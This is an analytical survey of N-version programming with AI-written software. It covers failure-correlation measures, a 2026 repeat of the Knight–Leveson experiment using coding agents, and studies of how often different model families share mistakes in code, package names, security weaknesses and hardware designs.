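Nogueira and colleagues use a *pairwise overlap score*, Z, to judge whether an overlap could be chance. It imagines shuffling each version's failures at random among the tests and measures how far the observed overlap lies from the average shuffle, in standard deviations:

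Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / [T²(T − 1)]

In the example, V is 0.60 and Z is about 4.1. The normal distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 46,000 for a Z this high, which is too low because there are so few failures. Counting the possible shuffles directly gives about 1 in 1,100, which is still strong evidence against independence.

The *Knight–Leveson z-statistic* tests a whole group of versions at once. Ron and colleagues reuse it in their repetition of the 1986 experiment. Let p_i be the share of tests that version i fails. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given test is

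P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

and the probability that exactly one version fails is

P₁ = Σ p_i × (the product of 1 − p_j over all the other versions)

That leaves P_m = 1 − P₀ − P₁ for two or more failures. Testers count the tests on which at least two versions really did fail, K, and calculate

z = (K − T × P_m) / √[T × P_m(1 − P_m)]

A value above 2.576 rejects independence at the 99% level. For the two versions in the example, P_m is 1/36 and z is 3.5. Here z is lower than Z because it treats each version's failure count as random, while Z treats the counts as fixed. With a large group, z can show that coincident failures are too common for independence, but not which versions are responsible.

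None of these numbers tells a maker how much a second version helps. For that, Almeida and colleagues use the *reliability improvement ratio*:

R = PFD_A / PFD_AB

PFD_A is the average probability of failure of a single version, PFD_AB is that of a 1-out-of-2 pair, and R is the ratio PFD_A/PFD_AB. In the example, a single version fails 5 tests in 30 and the pair fails 4 in 30, so R is 1.25. If failures were independent, the pair would fail with probability (5/30)², and R would be 6.

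| Measure | Result in the example | Under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failures | 4 | 0.83 |
| φ | 0.76 | 0 |
| Z | 4.1 | 0 |
| Knight–Leveson z | 3.5 | 0 |
| R | 1.25 | 6 |

*Redundancy effectiveness* answers a similar question for majority voting. Nogueira and colleagues call a version or a voting system fully correct on a problem if it passes every test, and define

effectiveness = (C_vote − C_single) / (C_indep − C_single)

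C_single is the share of problems on which single versions are fully correct, C_vote is the share on which voting is, and C_indep is the share voting would get fully correct if failures were independent. The result is the fraction of the possible gain, from C_single to C_indep, that voting achieves.

When three versions each fail one of 30 tests, none is fully correct on its own. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would get any given test right with probability 0.9967, and all 30 right with probability 0.9967³⁰, or about 0.91. In a single trio, voting either gets every test right, because the three failures fall on different tests, or fails because at least two of them coincide. Nogueira and colleagues therefore add up the gains over many trios before dividing the actual gain by the gain expected under independence. If voting is fully correct for 40 out of 100 such trios,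 effectiveness is 0.40/0.91, or 0.44.

A failure vector does not record what the wrong answer was. Ron and colleagues' program has 241 output bits, and a version fails a test if any of them is wrong, so two versions can fail the same test with errors in different bits. Their outputs would then differ, and a system that compares outputs could stop safely. Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues both count every such case as a failure of the vote, which is pessimistic. When the only outputs are "shut down" and "carry on", two versions that fail the same test always give the same wrong answer.

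### How the failure measures can mislead

Two versions' failures can be correlated even if the versions do not contain the same mistake. Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that when tests vary in difficulty, shared failures rise above the baseline even if the versions' faults are unrelated. These failures would still affect a pair in use, but a tester cannot infer their cause from their number.

The excess over the baseline also depends on the number of easy tests. If the testers in the worked example add 970 tests that both versions pass, the two still share 4 of their 5 failures. The baseline drops from 0.83 to 0.025, so the observed overlap rises from about 5 to 160 times the baseline. R stays at 1.25, although independence would now give 200. Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem of unequal difficulty by analysing ordinary inputs and edge cases (such as the largest permitted input)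 separately, but difficulty still varies within each category.

Z also depends on the number of tests, T, because it equals φ × √(T − 1). If the worked example had 300 tests, with 50 failures for each version and 40 shared, φ would still be 0.76 but Z would rise from 4.1 to 13. Nogueira and colleagues report an average Z of 2.04 for ordinary inputs and 3.39 for edge cases, and conclude that failures are more closely aligned on edge cases. At least part of this increase comes from the number of tests, because they used ten ordinary tests per problem, which limits Z to 3, and about 21 edge cases, which allows it to reach about 4.5.

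φ is undefined for a version that never fails, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This matters more as generators improve. Of Ron and colleagues' 48 versions, 27 passed all million tests. When they paired versions written in different languages, φ was undefined for 615 of the 761 pairs. Those pairs had no coincident failures, but an average of φ leaves them out. The average over the remaining 146 pairs shows how faulty versions resemble each other, not how well a randomly chosen pair would work.

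A low φ does not always mean that the diversity is useful either. Suppose one version fails 50 of 1,000 tests and another fails 5, all of which are among the 50. φ is only 0.31, because the two vectors differ on 45 tests. But the worse version contributes nothing, because the pair fails on the same 5 tests as the better version alone.

Different failure vectors can come from the same fault. Imagine two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, both using 32-bit integers, which cannot hold values above 2,147,483,647. One multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result:

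```c
int total = n * (n + 1) / 2;
```

The other adds the numbers one at a time:

```c
int total = 0;
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) total += i;
```

On a typical machine, where numbers that are too large wrap round to negative values, the first program goes wrong from n = 46,341, when the product no longer fits. The second goes wrong from n = 65,536, when the sum no longer fits. Both programs contain the same mistake about the size of the numbers, and both fail on every larger input, but their failures look different if the tests contain many values between these two. Almeida and colleagues put programs with identical failure vectors into one *score class*. Counting these classes can exaggerate the number of distinct faults. In one of Nogueira and colleagues' problems, 34 faulty programs had 16 failure patterns but mostly shared one misconception. Failure vectors are still the right basis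 for estimating how often a pair fails on inputs like those tested, but predicting what will happen on other inputs requires finding the faults.

If versions failed independently, R would equal one divided by the PFD, so what counts as a high R depends on how reliable the versions are. An R of 10 matches independence for versions that fail on one demand in ten, but is far below it for versions that fail on one in a million. One of Almeida and colleagues' pools of AI-written programs has an R of about 11,500 at an average PFD of 10⁻⁷, where independence would give 10 million.

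R can be in the thousands without any diversity. A program that fails one of Almeida and colleagues' 5,000 tests has a PFD of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so a pool can average 10⁻⁷ only if nearly all its programs are perfect. If one program in 2,000 is faulty and all the faulty ones fail the same test, the average PFD is 10⁻⁷. A random pair can fail only if both programs are faulty, which is true of one pair in four million, so the average PFD of a pair is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and R is 2,000. Pairs do better than single programs here only because at least one of the two programs is very likely to be perfect.

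A bad version can also produce a huge R. Suppose A fails 500 of 1,000 tests and B fails one, which A fails too. Dividing A's PFD by the pair's gives an R of 500, and using the average of the two versions' PFDs gives about 250, but the pair fails exactly as often as B alone. Almeida and colleagues paired human-written programs with programs from open models that they ran themselves. For one specification R exceeded 2.9 million, a figure they call deceptive because nearly all the pair's reliability came from the human program. Dividing the better version's PFD by the pair's avoids this problem. For A and B that ratio is 1, meaning that A adds nothing.

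## The Knight–Leveson experiment repeated with coding agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues gave AI coding agents the same specification that Knight and Leveson had given to students four decades earlier. This allows a fairly direct comparison of how AI-written and human-written versions fail.

### Twenty-seven student programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used a task from an aerospace company. A program receives up to 100 points from a simulated radar and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It tests fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and combines the answers by rules that vary from input to input. For each input, the program produces 241 true-or-false results, all of which must be right.

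Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Every student got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all the versions.

The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, using a heavily tested program as the oracle. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the number expected under independence at 127. The z-statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence. Similar teaching does not explain the result, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.

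### What the students got wrong

Knight and Leveson counted 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent with exact numbers, but the specification required a supplied function that compares only six significant digits, so they give different answers in borderline cases. This fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

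Another fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at the second point is then 0 or 180 degrees, depending on the points' order, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231. How often programs with the same mistake fail together therefore depends on the rest of each program.

Different mistakes can also cause shared failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures. They attributed this to some special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution at once, which makes those inputs difficult in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. They also concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce such faults.

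### The dispute over the result

Avizienis's rules for N-version programming had become strict by 1990. He and three former students argued that the 1986 experiment had measured a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming. They said stricter development would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited a later experiment at UCLA in which identical faults were rare among six programs written in six languages.

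In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's method as published at the time, and that both experiments isolated their programmers in the same way. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed much of the algorithms, so the programs could not differ much.

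The reply is convincing on the statistical question. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested twenty programs written under rules close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that a vote should not count as failed when the wrong versions give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 results and got the same outcome.

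Knight and Leveson claimed only that the failures of these programs were not independent, so calculations assuming independence could be much too optimistic. They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless.

### Sixty-nine attempts by coding agents

Ron and colleagues used five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They paired these with different models to make 23 combinations, and each combination wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. Of the 21 that failed, twelve did not produce the required file, five crashed and four gave an incorrect output.

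The researchers ran the 48 admitted versions on a million random inputs. Of these versions, 27 never failed, 20 failed on fewer than 1,000 inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115.36 expected if the versions failed independently (a z-score of 29.2).

The observed number of inputs with coincident failures is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students. This ratio doesn't reflect how many versions fail on each input, so the agents' lower ratio may not mean that their versions are more diverse.

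The correlations (φ) between failure vectors fill that gap. The 21 faulty versions make 210 pairs, and in 121 of these φ is 1, so both versions fail on exactly the same inputs. Versions with identical failures form groups, and a group of n versions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 21 versions, 121 pairs can only come from one group of sixteen (120 pairs) and one group of two (1 pair).

The counts by language show that the large group consists of eight Rust, four Pascal and four Python versions. It must also include versions from all four harnesses other than Codex, whose admitted versions never failed. All sixteen fail on the same 419 inputs. Two other versions, including the worst one, fail on these inputs and on others, so 18 of the 48 versions are wrong on each of the 419. In the student experiment, seven in ten coincident failures involved only two or three of the 27 versions.

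The same group explains why the ratio of observed to expected coincident failures drops when the languages are pooled. Each language alone has 419 coincident-failure inputs, which is 17 times the expected number for Python, 85 times for Rust and 155 times for Pascal. The pooled ratio is only 3.7, mainly because pooling raises the expected number while hardly changing the observed one. The worst version fails on so many inputs that its failures would often overlap with other versions' failures by chance, so the lower ratio doesn't show that mixing languages helped. Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for each language but also finds far more coincident failures than independence predicts.

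### The wrong circle

Rust versions failed only on conditions 9 and 14, so the 419 shared failures must come from these two conditions. Both depend on whether three points fit within or on a circle of a given radius. A program can check this by finding the smallest circle that contains the points and comparing its radius with the given radius. Many versions instead calculated the *circumcircle*, the circle that passes through all three points.

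If the three points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, the smallest circle containing them is the circumcircle, which passes through all three. If one angle is above 90 degrees, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. The circumcircle is then bigger, and it grows without limit as the points approach a straight line.

With a permitted radius of 6, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit, because a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three. A faulty version uses the circle that passes through all three points, which has a radius of 13, and reports that they don't fit.

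Ron and colleagues show a typical example, a Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program first checks that no two points are further apart than the permitted diameter. For a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, this check is enough, but the program also calculates the circumcircle and rejects points that fit.

The mistake rarely affects the output, because condition 9 holds if *any* suitable set of three points is too spread out. If the program misjudges one set but another in the same input really is too spread out, it still gives the right answer. It is still puzzling that no Rust version failed on condition 2, which applies the same test to three consecutive points. There are usually more sets of consecutive points, so errors are hidden more often, but that may not be the whole explanation.

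### A false sentence about angles

Conditions 3 and 10 test whether the angle at the second of three points is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is a number supplied with the input. The angle can be measured as θ in one direction or 2π − θ in the other. According to the specification's glossary, "Either can be used in this problem".

With exact numbers this is true, because θ is below π − ε exactly when 2π − θ is above π + ε. But the specification also requires comparisons to six significant digits. Suppose ε is 3 and θ is 0.141591:

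| Direction | Angle | Threshold | Result to six digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way | 0.141591 | π − 3 = 0.141593 | Angle is smaller, condition met |
| The other way | 6.141594 | π + 3 = 6.141593 | Both are 6.14159, condition not met |

Two programmers can both follow the glossary and get different answers, and the oracle will mark one of them wrong. The failing versions from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used the larger angle, while the oracle uses the smaller one.

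This is a fault in the specification, which permits something that its own rule on precision makes unsafe. The circle mistake, by contrast, is a wrong shortcut that the models shared. The specification asks whether the points fit inside a circle and never suggests that the circle must pass through them, but the models used a familiar formula that answers a similar question. Ron and colleagues conclude that the implementation faults trace back to a small set of "specification weaknesses", but the circle mistake, the most important of these faults, doesn't fit that description.

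The shortcut also caused nearly all the coincident failures. Only ten of the 429 inputs on which they occurred lie outside the 419, so the angle problem can account for ten at most. Correcting the glossary would remove the angle problem, but the shortcut cannot be removed the same way because there is no wrong sentence about circles to correct.

The balance can differ on another task. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes twenty programs with 61 distinct faults, seven of which were similar across versions. Only two of the seven were difficult faults, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

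### Changing the language or the harness

Ron and colleagues compared φ within and across harnesses, and across languages. Adding back the pairs with a failure-free version, for which φ is undefined, shows how often any two versions failed together at all:

| Pair | Identical failures, where both versions are faulty | At least one coincident failure, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 40 of 64 (63%) | 48 of 367 (13%) |
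| Different languages | 81 of 146 (55%) | 106 of 761 (14%) |
| Same harness | 34 of 52 (65%) | 46 of 221 (21%) |
| Different harnesses | 87 of 158 (55%) | 108 of 907 (12%) |

Changing the language made no real difference to the chance that a pair would fail together. Changing the harness seems to have helped, but part of the apparent benefit is due to Codex. None of its eleven admitted versions failed, so no pair containing one of them could fail together. Without Codex, the chance is 28% for pairs from the same harness and 22% for pairs from different harnesses. That difference could easily be random, because a single mistake causes nearly all the coincident failures.

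The harness comparison also confounds the effects of harness and model. Claude Code and Codex normally run their own developers' models, so changing the harness often changes the model too.

### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible triples from the 48 versions and applied majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a triple, and 11,844 triples never failed. They call this clear evidence in favour of N-version programming with coding agents, but most of the gain did not come from versions failing on different inputs.

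A single faulty version can't outvote two failure-free ones, so a triple with at least two failure-free versions never fails. There are 10,296 such triples (2,925 with three failure-free versions and 7,371 with two), and they make up 87% of the triples that never failed. The other 7,000 triples each contain at least two faulty versions, and 1,548 of them (22%) also never failed. Differences between faulty versions protected the result only in those 1,548 triples.

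The average is also misleading because the worst version causes 56% of all single-version failures, and voting almost eliminates its effect, since the other two versions in a triple usually outvote it. Without this version, single versions average 173 failures and triples average 123, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%. Longer testing would have been a simpler remedy. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 13% chance of passing 200 random tests, and practically no chance of passing 2,000.

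Voting did little against the circle mistake, which affects 18 of the 48 versions (38%). Of all triples, 5,406 (31%) contain at least two of those versions, and another 46 contain both members of the small group with identical failures. The total, 5,452, equals the number of triples that failed. A 1-out-of-2 pair does better, because both versions have the circle mistake in only 14% of pairs.

The students' programs gained far more from redundancy. The figures below for student pairs and triples follow from Knight and Leveson's counts of how many versions failed on each input.

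| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million, single version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Average failures per million, 1-out-of-2 pair | 13 | 57 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but their pairs and triples were worse. A triple of student programs failed about a nineteenth as often as a single student program, while a triple of agents' programs failed about a third as often as a single agent's program. The students made a wider range of mistakes. One very bad program does not explain the difference, because the worst student program also caused about half of the students' failures. The comparison is not exact, since the random inputs may not have been equally hard and the agents had no chance to correct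 rejected programs.

Using Codex for every version would have been the best choice on this task. Its eleven admitted programs never failed, so mixing in another harness could not have improved on them. But a maker would have needed to know that in advance.

### What one specification can show

Almost every coincident failure among the agents' versions comes from one geometric mistake. A task in which that mistake was harder to make might have produced hardly any coincident failures, and one with several easy mistakes might have spread the failures over different groups of versions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that different models and harnesses can make the same mistake, but a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

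Each combination of harness, model and language also produced only one version. Ron and colleagues note that running the generators again would probably change the exact failure counts. Without repeats, the experiment lacks the most useful comparison for forced diversity, which is between pairs of versions from different generators (AB pairs, in Littlewood and Miller's terms) and pairs from the same generator run twice (AA pairs).

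The 48 versions are also not independent samples of how models approach the problem, because the same 23 combinations recur in all three languages. A model that uses the wrong circle in Python may well use it again in Rust, so some of the apparent similarity between languages may come from using the same models in each.

The specification has been public since the 1980s, so the models may have been trained on it, perhaps along with existing solutions. This could make their versions both more reliable and more alike than they would be on a new task.

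## Different model families on the same coding problems

In July 2026 Nogueira and colleagues published a comparison that Ron and colleagues' experiment lacked. They compared programs from different models with repeated programs from the same model on 224 problems. Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model, but still far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

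### Problems, programs and tests

The problems come from programming contests, where the task statement specifies the exact correct output. Nogueira and colleagues started from a collection of 1,651 problems, each with 150 solutions written by six AI models. They dropped 824 problems as too hard because fewer than half of these solutions passed at least a third of the tests, and 342 as too easy because more than half passed at least 95% of the tests. They also dropped 255 problems whose human solutions averaged under 50 lines and six that allowed more than one correct output.

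The researchers then replaced the tests. One AI agent wrote scripts to generate inputs, a second checked that the inputs obeyed the problem's limits, and human-written solutions supplied the correct outputs. Each problem got ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases. When the researchers planted small errors in the human solutions, the tests caught 86% of them.

Twelve models from six developers wrote the programs:

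| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS 120B |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 12B |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and 14B |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek Coder V2 16B |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 14B |

Each model wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompting styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. That makes 900 programs per problem and about 200,000 in all. Changing the language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

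Three basic tests screened the programs, and 41% failed this screening. Another 40% passed every test. The remaining 19% passed the screening but failed at least one later test, and all the failures in the analysis come from these programs. GPT-OSS got 80% of its programs fully right, DeepSeek V3.2 79% and GPT-4.1-mini 71%, while the weakest models stayed below 30%.

### How often the programs failed together

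Among the partly correct programs, the pairwise overlap score Z averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Independent failures would give a score of 0. Averaged across problems, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, using a threshold that independent failures should cross about 5% of the time. On edge cases, the share was 71.8%.

The two averages are closer together when converted to the correlation φ, which does not depend on the number of tests. They become roughly 0.68 for ordinary inputs and 0.77 for edge cases. The 65.9% may also be too high. Two programs that each fail one test out of ten will fail the same one by chance one time in ten, yet such a pair gets the maximum Z of 3. If Nogueira and colleagues judged significance directly from Z, they counted these pairs as significant when they are not. The main conclusion would probably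 hold under a stricter count, because the average correlation is high.

Pairs of programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models on ordinary inputs, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. These differences are about 0.12 and 0.18 in φ, so most of the correlation remains when the models differ. Only seven of the 66 pairs of different models share a developer, so the different-model results mostly reflect different families.

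Correlation varied widely between pairs of models. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, with a Z of 0.80 (a φ of about 0.27). Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek Coder V2, both weak models, had a Z of 2.40 (a φ of about 0.80). In general, the stronger a model was, the less its failures resembled those of other models. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

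The programs' text also varied by model. In C++, the CodeBLEU similarity was 0.76 for two programs from the same model and 0.55 for two from different models, and the difference came mostly from names and keywords. How similar a model's programs are to each other seems to have little to do with its size. Gemma 3's programs for the same problem had a similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for Qwen 2.5, a model of about the same size.

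### What voting gained

To see what this correlation costs, Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes among three and five admitted programs. They counted a vote as reliable on a problem if the majority passed every test. A single program had an average reliability of 0.88, three had 0.90 and five had 0.91. (Only 68% of the admitted programs passed every test, so the voting figures probably leave out the edge cases or weight the problems differently.)

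Redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain possible under independence that voting achieves, was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. It depended heavily on whether the programs came from the same model:

| Programs in the vote | Reliability, three | Effectiveness, three | Reliability, five | Effectiveness, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
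| From at least two models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Each of the twelve models gained more from voting with other models' programs than with more of its own. This is the best evidence so far that changing the model reduces coincident failures and doesn't just change how the code looks.

Votes within one model were more reliable in the reliability columns, which seems to contradict this, but that is because good models are overrepresented among them. A model with 75 admitted programs for a problem can form about 29 times as many trios as a model with 25, so the single-model average is mostly an average over strong models. Effectiveness is therefore the fairer measure of what diversity adds. It doesn't measure how good the resulting system is, though, and a maker who only wants few failures may do better with a strong model and little diversity.

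### Why a single good model can beat a mixed group

GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least correlated pair, had the highest effectiveness, at 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. The most reliable pair was GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, with a reliability of 0.97. No combination of models did better than GPT-OSS alone, which reached 0.98.

A group can have high effectiveness and still do worse than its best member, because Nogueira and colleagues measure the gain over the average member. Suppose a strong program is right on 98% of problems and two weak ones on 80% each, for an average of 86%. A vote that is right on 90% gains four points over that average but is eight points below the strong program alone.

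Even independent failures don't guarantee that a vote beats its best member. Let the strong version fail with probability a and each of two weaker versions with probability b. If failures are independent, the vote fails with probability

b² + 2ab(1 − b)

The first term is the chance that both weak versions fail, whether or not the strong one does. The second is the chance that the strong version and exactly one weak version fail. With a = 0.02, the vote is worse than the strong version alone when b exceeds 0.125. The average program in the voting experiment failed about 12% of the time, so adding two like it would barely have helped GPT-OSS even if failures were independent. Correlation makes the vote much worse. If the two weak versions each fail 12% of the time and share half of those failures, the vote fails at least 6% of the time.

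In a trio of programs drawn from only two models, at least two come from the same model. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied two of the three, both could contain a mistake it tended to repeat and outvote a correct GPT-OSS program.

The result does not carry over to a 1-out-of-2 system, where a weak second version cannot outvote the strong one. The useful comparison for such a system is GPT-OSS paired with a different model against GPT-OSS run twice, which Nogueira and colleagues did not publish. Their advice to measure the best single model before building a group is sensible for either kind of system.

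### One mistake with sixteen failure patterns

The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs from fifteen problems, mainly ones with especially high or low overlap scores. This let them check whether a low score means different mistakes, and they found that it mostly did not.

One problem with a low score asks which values on a grid are connected, given their arrangement. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They ignored the arrangement and used overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions, so they could not distinguish between grids with the same totals but different layouts. Because each program used a slightly different shortcut, they failed on different grids. Half of the 34 came from two models, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and DeepSeek Coder V2.

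A pair of such programs still protects against some failures, so this is less discouraging for redundancy than Nogueira and colleagues suggest. But both shortcuts might fail at once on a different mix of grids in actual use, and ten tests would not reveal that risk.

The problems with high scores had simpler faults. In one problem, many programs repeated a step K times where a formula gives the answer immediately, so they all ran out of time on large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models produced none. In another problem, programs reserved so much memory for local variables that they crashed on the same inputs. A maker can avoid faults like these by adding one model that doesn't make the same mistake, but longer tests with large inputs would also find them, probably at lower cost.

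### Bugs that one model fixes and another does not

Another way to look for diversity is to find problems that one model solves and another doesn't. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen did this in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025), using ten open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of five families. The tasks were 164 bugs in short Java functions, 525 bugs from real Java projects (the Defects4J collection) and 454 contest problems. Each model attempted each task ten times and was counted as solving it if any attempt passed the tests.

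On Defects4J the best model fixed 112 bugs, and all ten together fixed 205, an increase of 83%. Even poor models contributed. The larger CodeLlama model fixed fewer than half as many bugs as the best model, but it fixed five that none of the other larger models could.

The 83% overstates what diversity adds, because the ten models had 100 attempts between them and the best model had ten. A fairer test gives two models five attempts each and compares their combined result with what the better model achieves in ten. On Defects4J, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite and Qwen3 14B, which come from different families, together fixed 22 more bugs than the better of the two did alone. But 17 of the 45 possible pairs did worse than their better member alone, fixing up to 15 fewer bugs.

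To find correct programs among the 100 candidates for each task, Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tried several ways of picking ten. The table shows how many tasks had at least one correct program among those ten, with similarity measured by CodeBLEU.

| Tasks solved | Short Java functions | Defects4J | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| All 100 candidates | 141 | 205 | 185 |
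| One candidate from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Ten candidates most like the rest | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| Ten candidates most unlike each other | 127 | 164 | 160 |

Choosing the candidates that most resemble the others gives very poor results, because models often produce similar-looking wrong programs. The researchers call this the "popularity trap". Part of the effect is mechanical, though, because ten near-copies amount to about one attempt at the problem rather than the ten that dissimilar programs would provide.

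This was also agreement between texts, whereas a voter in a running system compares outputs. Output voting can fail in the same way when a wrong answer is popular, as the wrong circle was in Ron and colleagues' experiment. The remedy of picking ten dissimilar programs doesn't transfer to voting, because it relies on a test suite to identify the good one afterwards, and a voter has no test suite while the system is running.

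The study gives some support to treating the model family as the unit of diversity. It looked at problems that only some of the small models had solved. In 11 of 15 comparisons, a larger model was more likely than the other larger models to solve the ones that the small model in its family had solved. CodeLlama was a clear exception.

### Invented packages and security weaknesses

Whole programs differ in many ways at once, so it helps to look at one kind of mistake at a time. An easy one to count is the use of packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made components that programs often load from public registries, and AI models sometimes invent their names. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. If several versions in a redundant system load the same invented package, one attack reaches them all.

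Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same 39,969 requests for Python or JavaScript code to five models from four developers and checked every package name against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions used invented names. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of invented names they shared by the number that either had invented. The average overlap was 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, 0.34, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from the same developer, had one of the lowest, 0.18.

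All five models invented 104 of the study's 2,282 distinct names, or under 5%. But those 104 names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. Each shared name appeared 26 times on average, and each other name fewer than two times. Counting distinct names therefore makes the models look more different than they are in use. Churilov did not report how often two models invented the same name in answer to the *same* request, which would be the closer equivalent of a coincident failure.

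The evidence on security weaknesses is patchier. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for three office scripts each. Of 17 kinds of weakness in the nine scripts, nine occurred in code from all three products and 14 in code from at least two. For example, all three email scripts let a crafted entry in the recipient list insert text into the message template. However, the study is tiny, and its weaknesses were identified by an AI reviewer told to list at most five per script. The reviewer listed exactly five every time, so the overlap depends partly on which five it reported. Copilot has also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so it may not be a separate family from ChatGPT.

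*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a larger comparison of 32 models from seven families, found that some weaknesses persisted. Two of them, log injection and HTTP response splitting, typically arise when a program copies a user's text without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries or parts of a web server's reply. Newer models were not reliably safer, and the latest proprietary ones had become worse at avoiding some memory and integer errors.

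By contrast, *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each of six models has its own recognisable profile of weaknesses. The researchers used a model's profile to predict where its web applications would be vulnerable. Predictions made with another model's profile were clearly worse, by far more than noise could explain. Both findings can be true, because models may share a list of common weaknesses and still put them in different places. An attack that works on one version might then fail on another. Nobody in these studies tried the same attacks on pairs of versions, so we don't know how often that would happen.

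### Hardware designs

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, and AI models can write these descriptions too. Three studies from 2026 compared model families on this task. None compared how often models failed on the same problems with how often they would if their failures were independent, so there is no hardware counterpart to the overlap scores for software.

In *NoTB*, the most informative study, Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four models from different families each write five designs for each of 78 tasks. They then used a formal tool to try to prove that pairs of designs give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. For each of the 70 tasks with usable results, they checked the largest group of equivalent designs against trusted tests.

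| Families represented in the largest group | Tasks | Group correct | Group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| Three | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| One | 36 | 15 | 21 |

In five tasks, models from two or more families produced wrong circuits that behave identically on every input. In most of the tasks where the largest group was wrong, it contained only one family, which suggests that exact agreement between families on a wrong design is fairly unusual. These counts understate coincident failures because the tool does not group circuits that fail on the same input but differ elsewhere.

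When Alvanaki and colleagues grouped the same designs by their behaviour on AI-written tests instead of by proven equivalence, weak tests made wrong designs look equivalent to right ones. Agreements among all four model families were correct 43% to 84% of the time, depending on which model wrote the tests.

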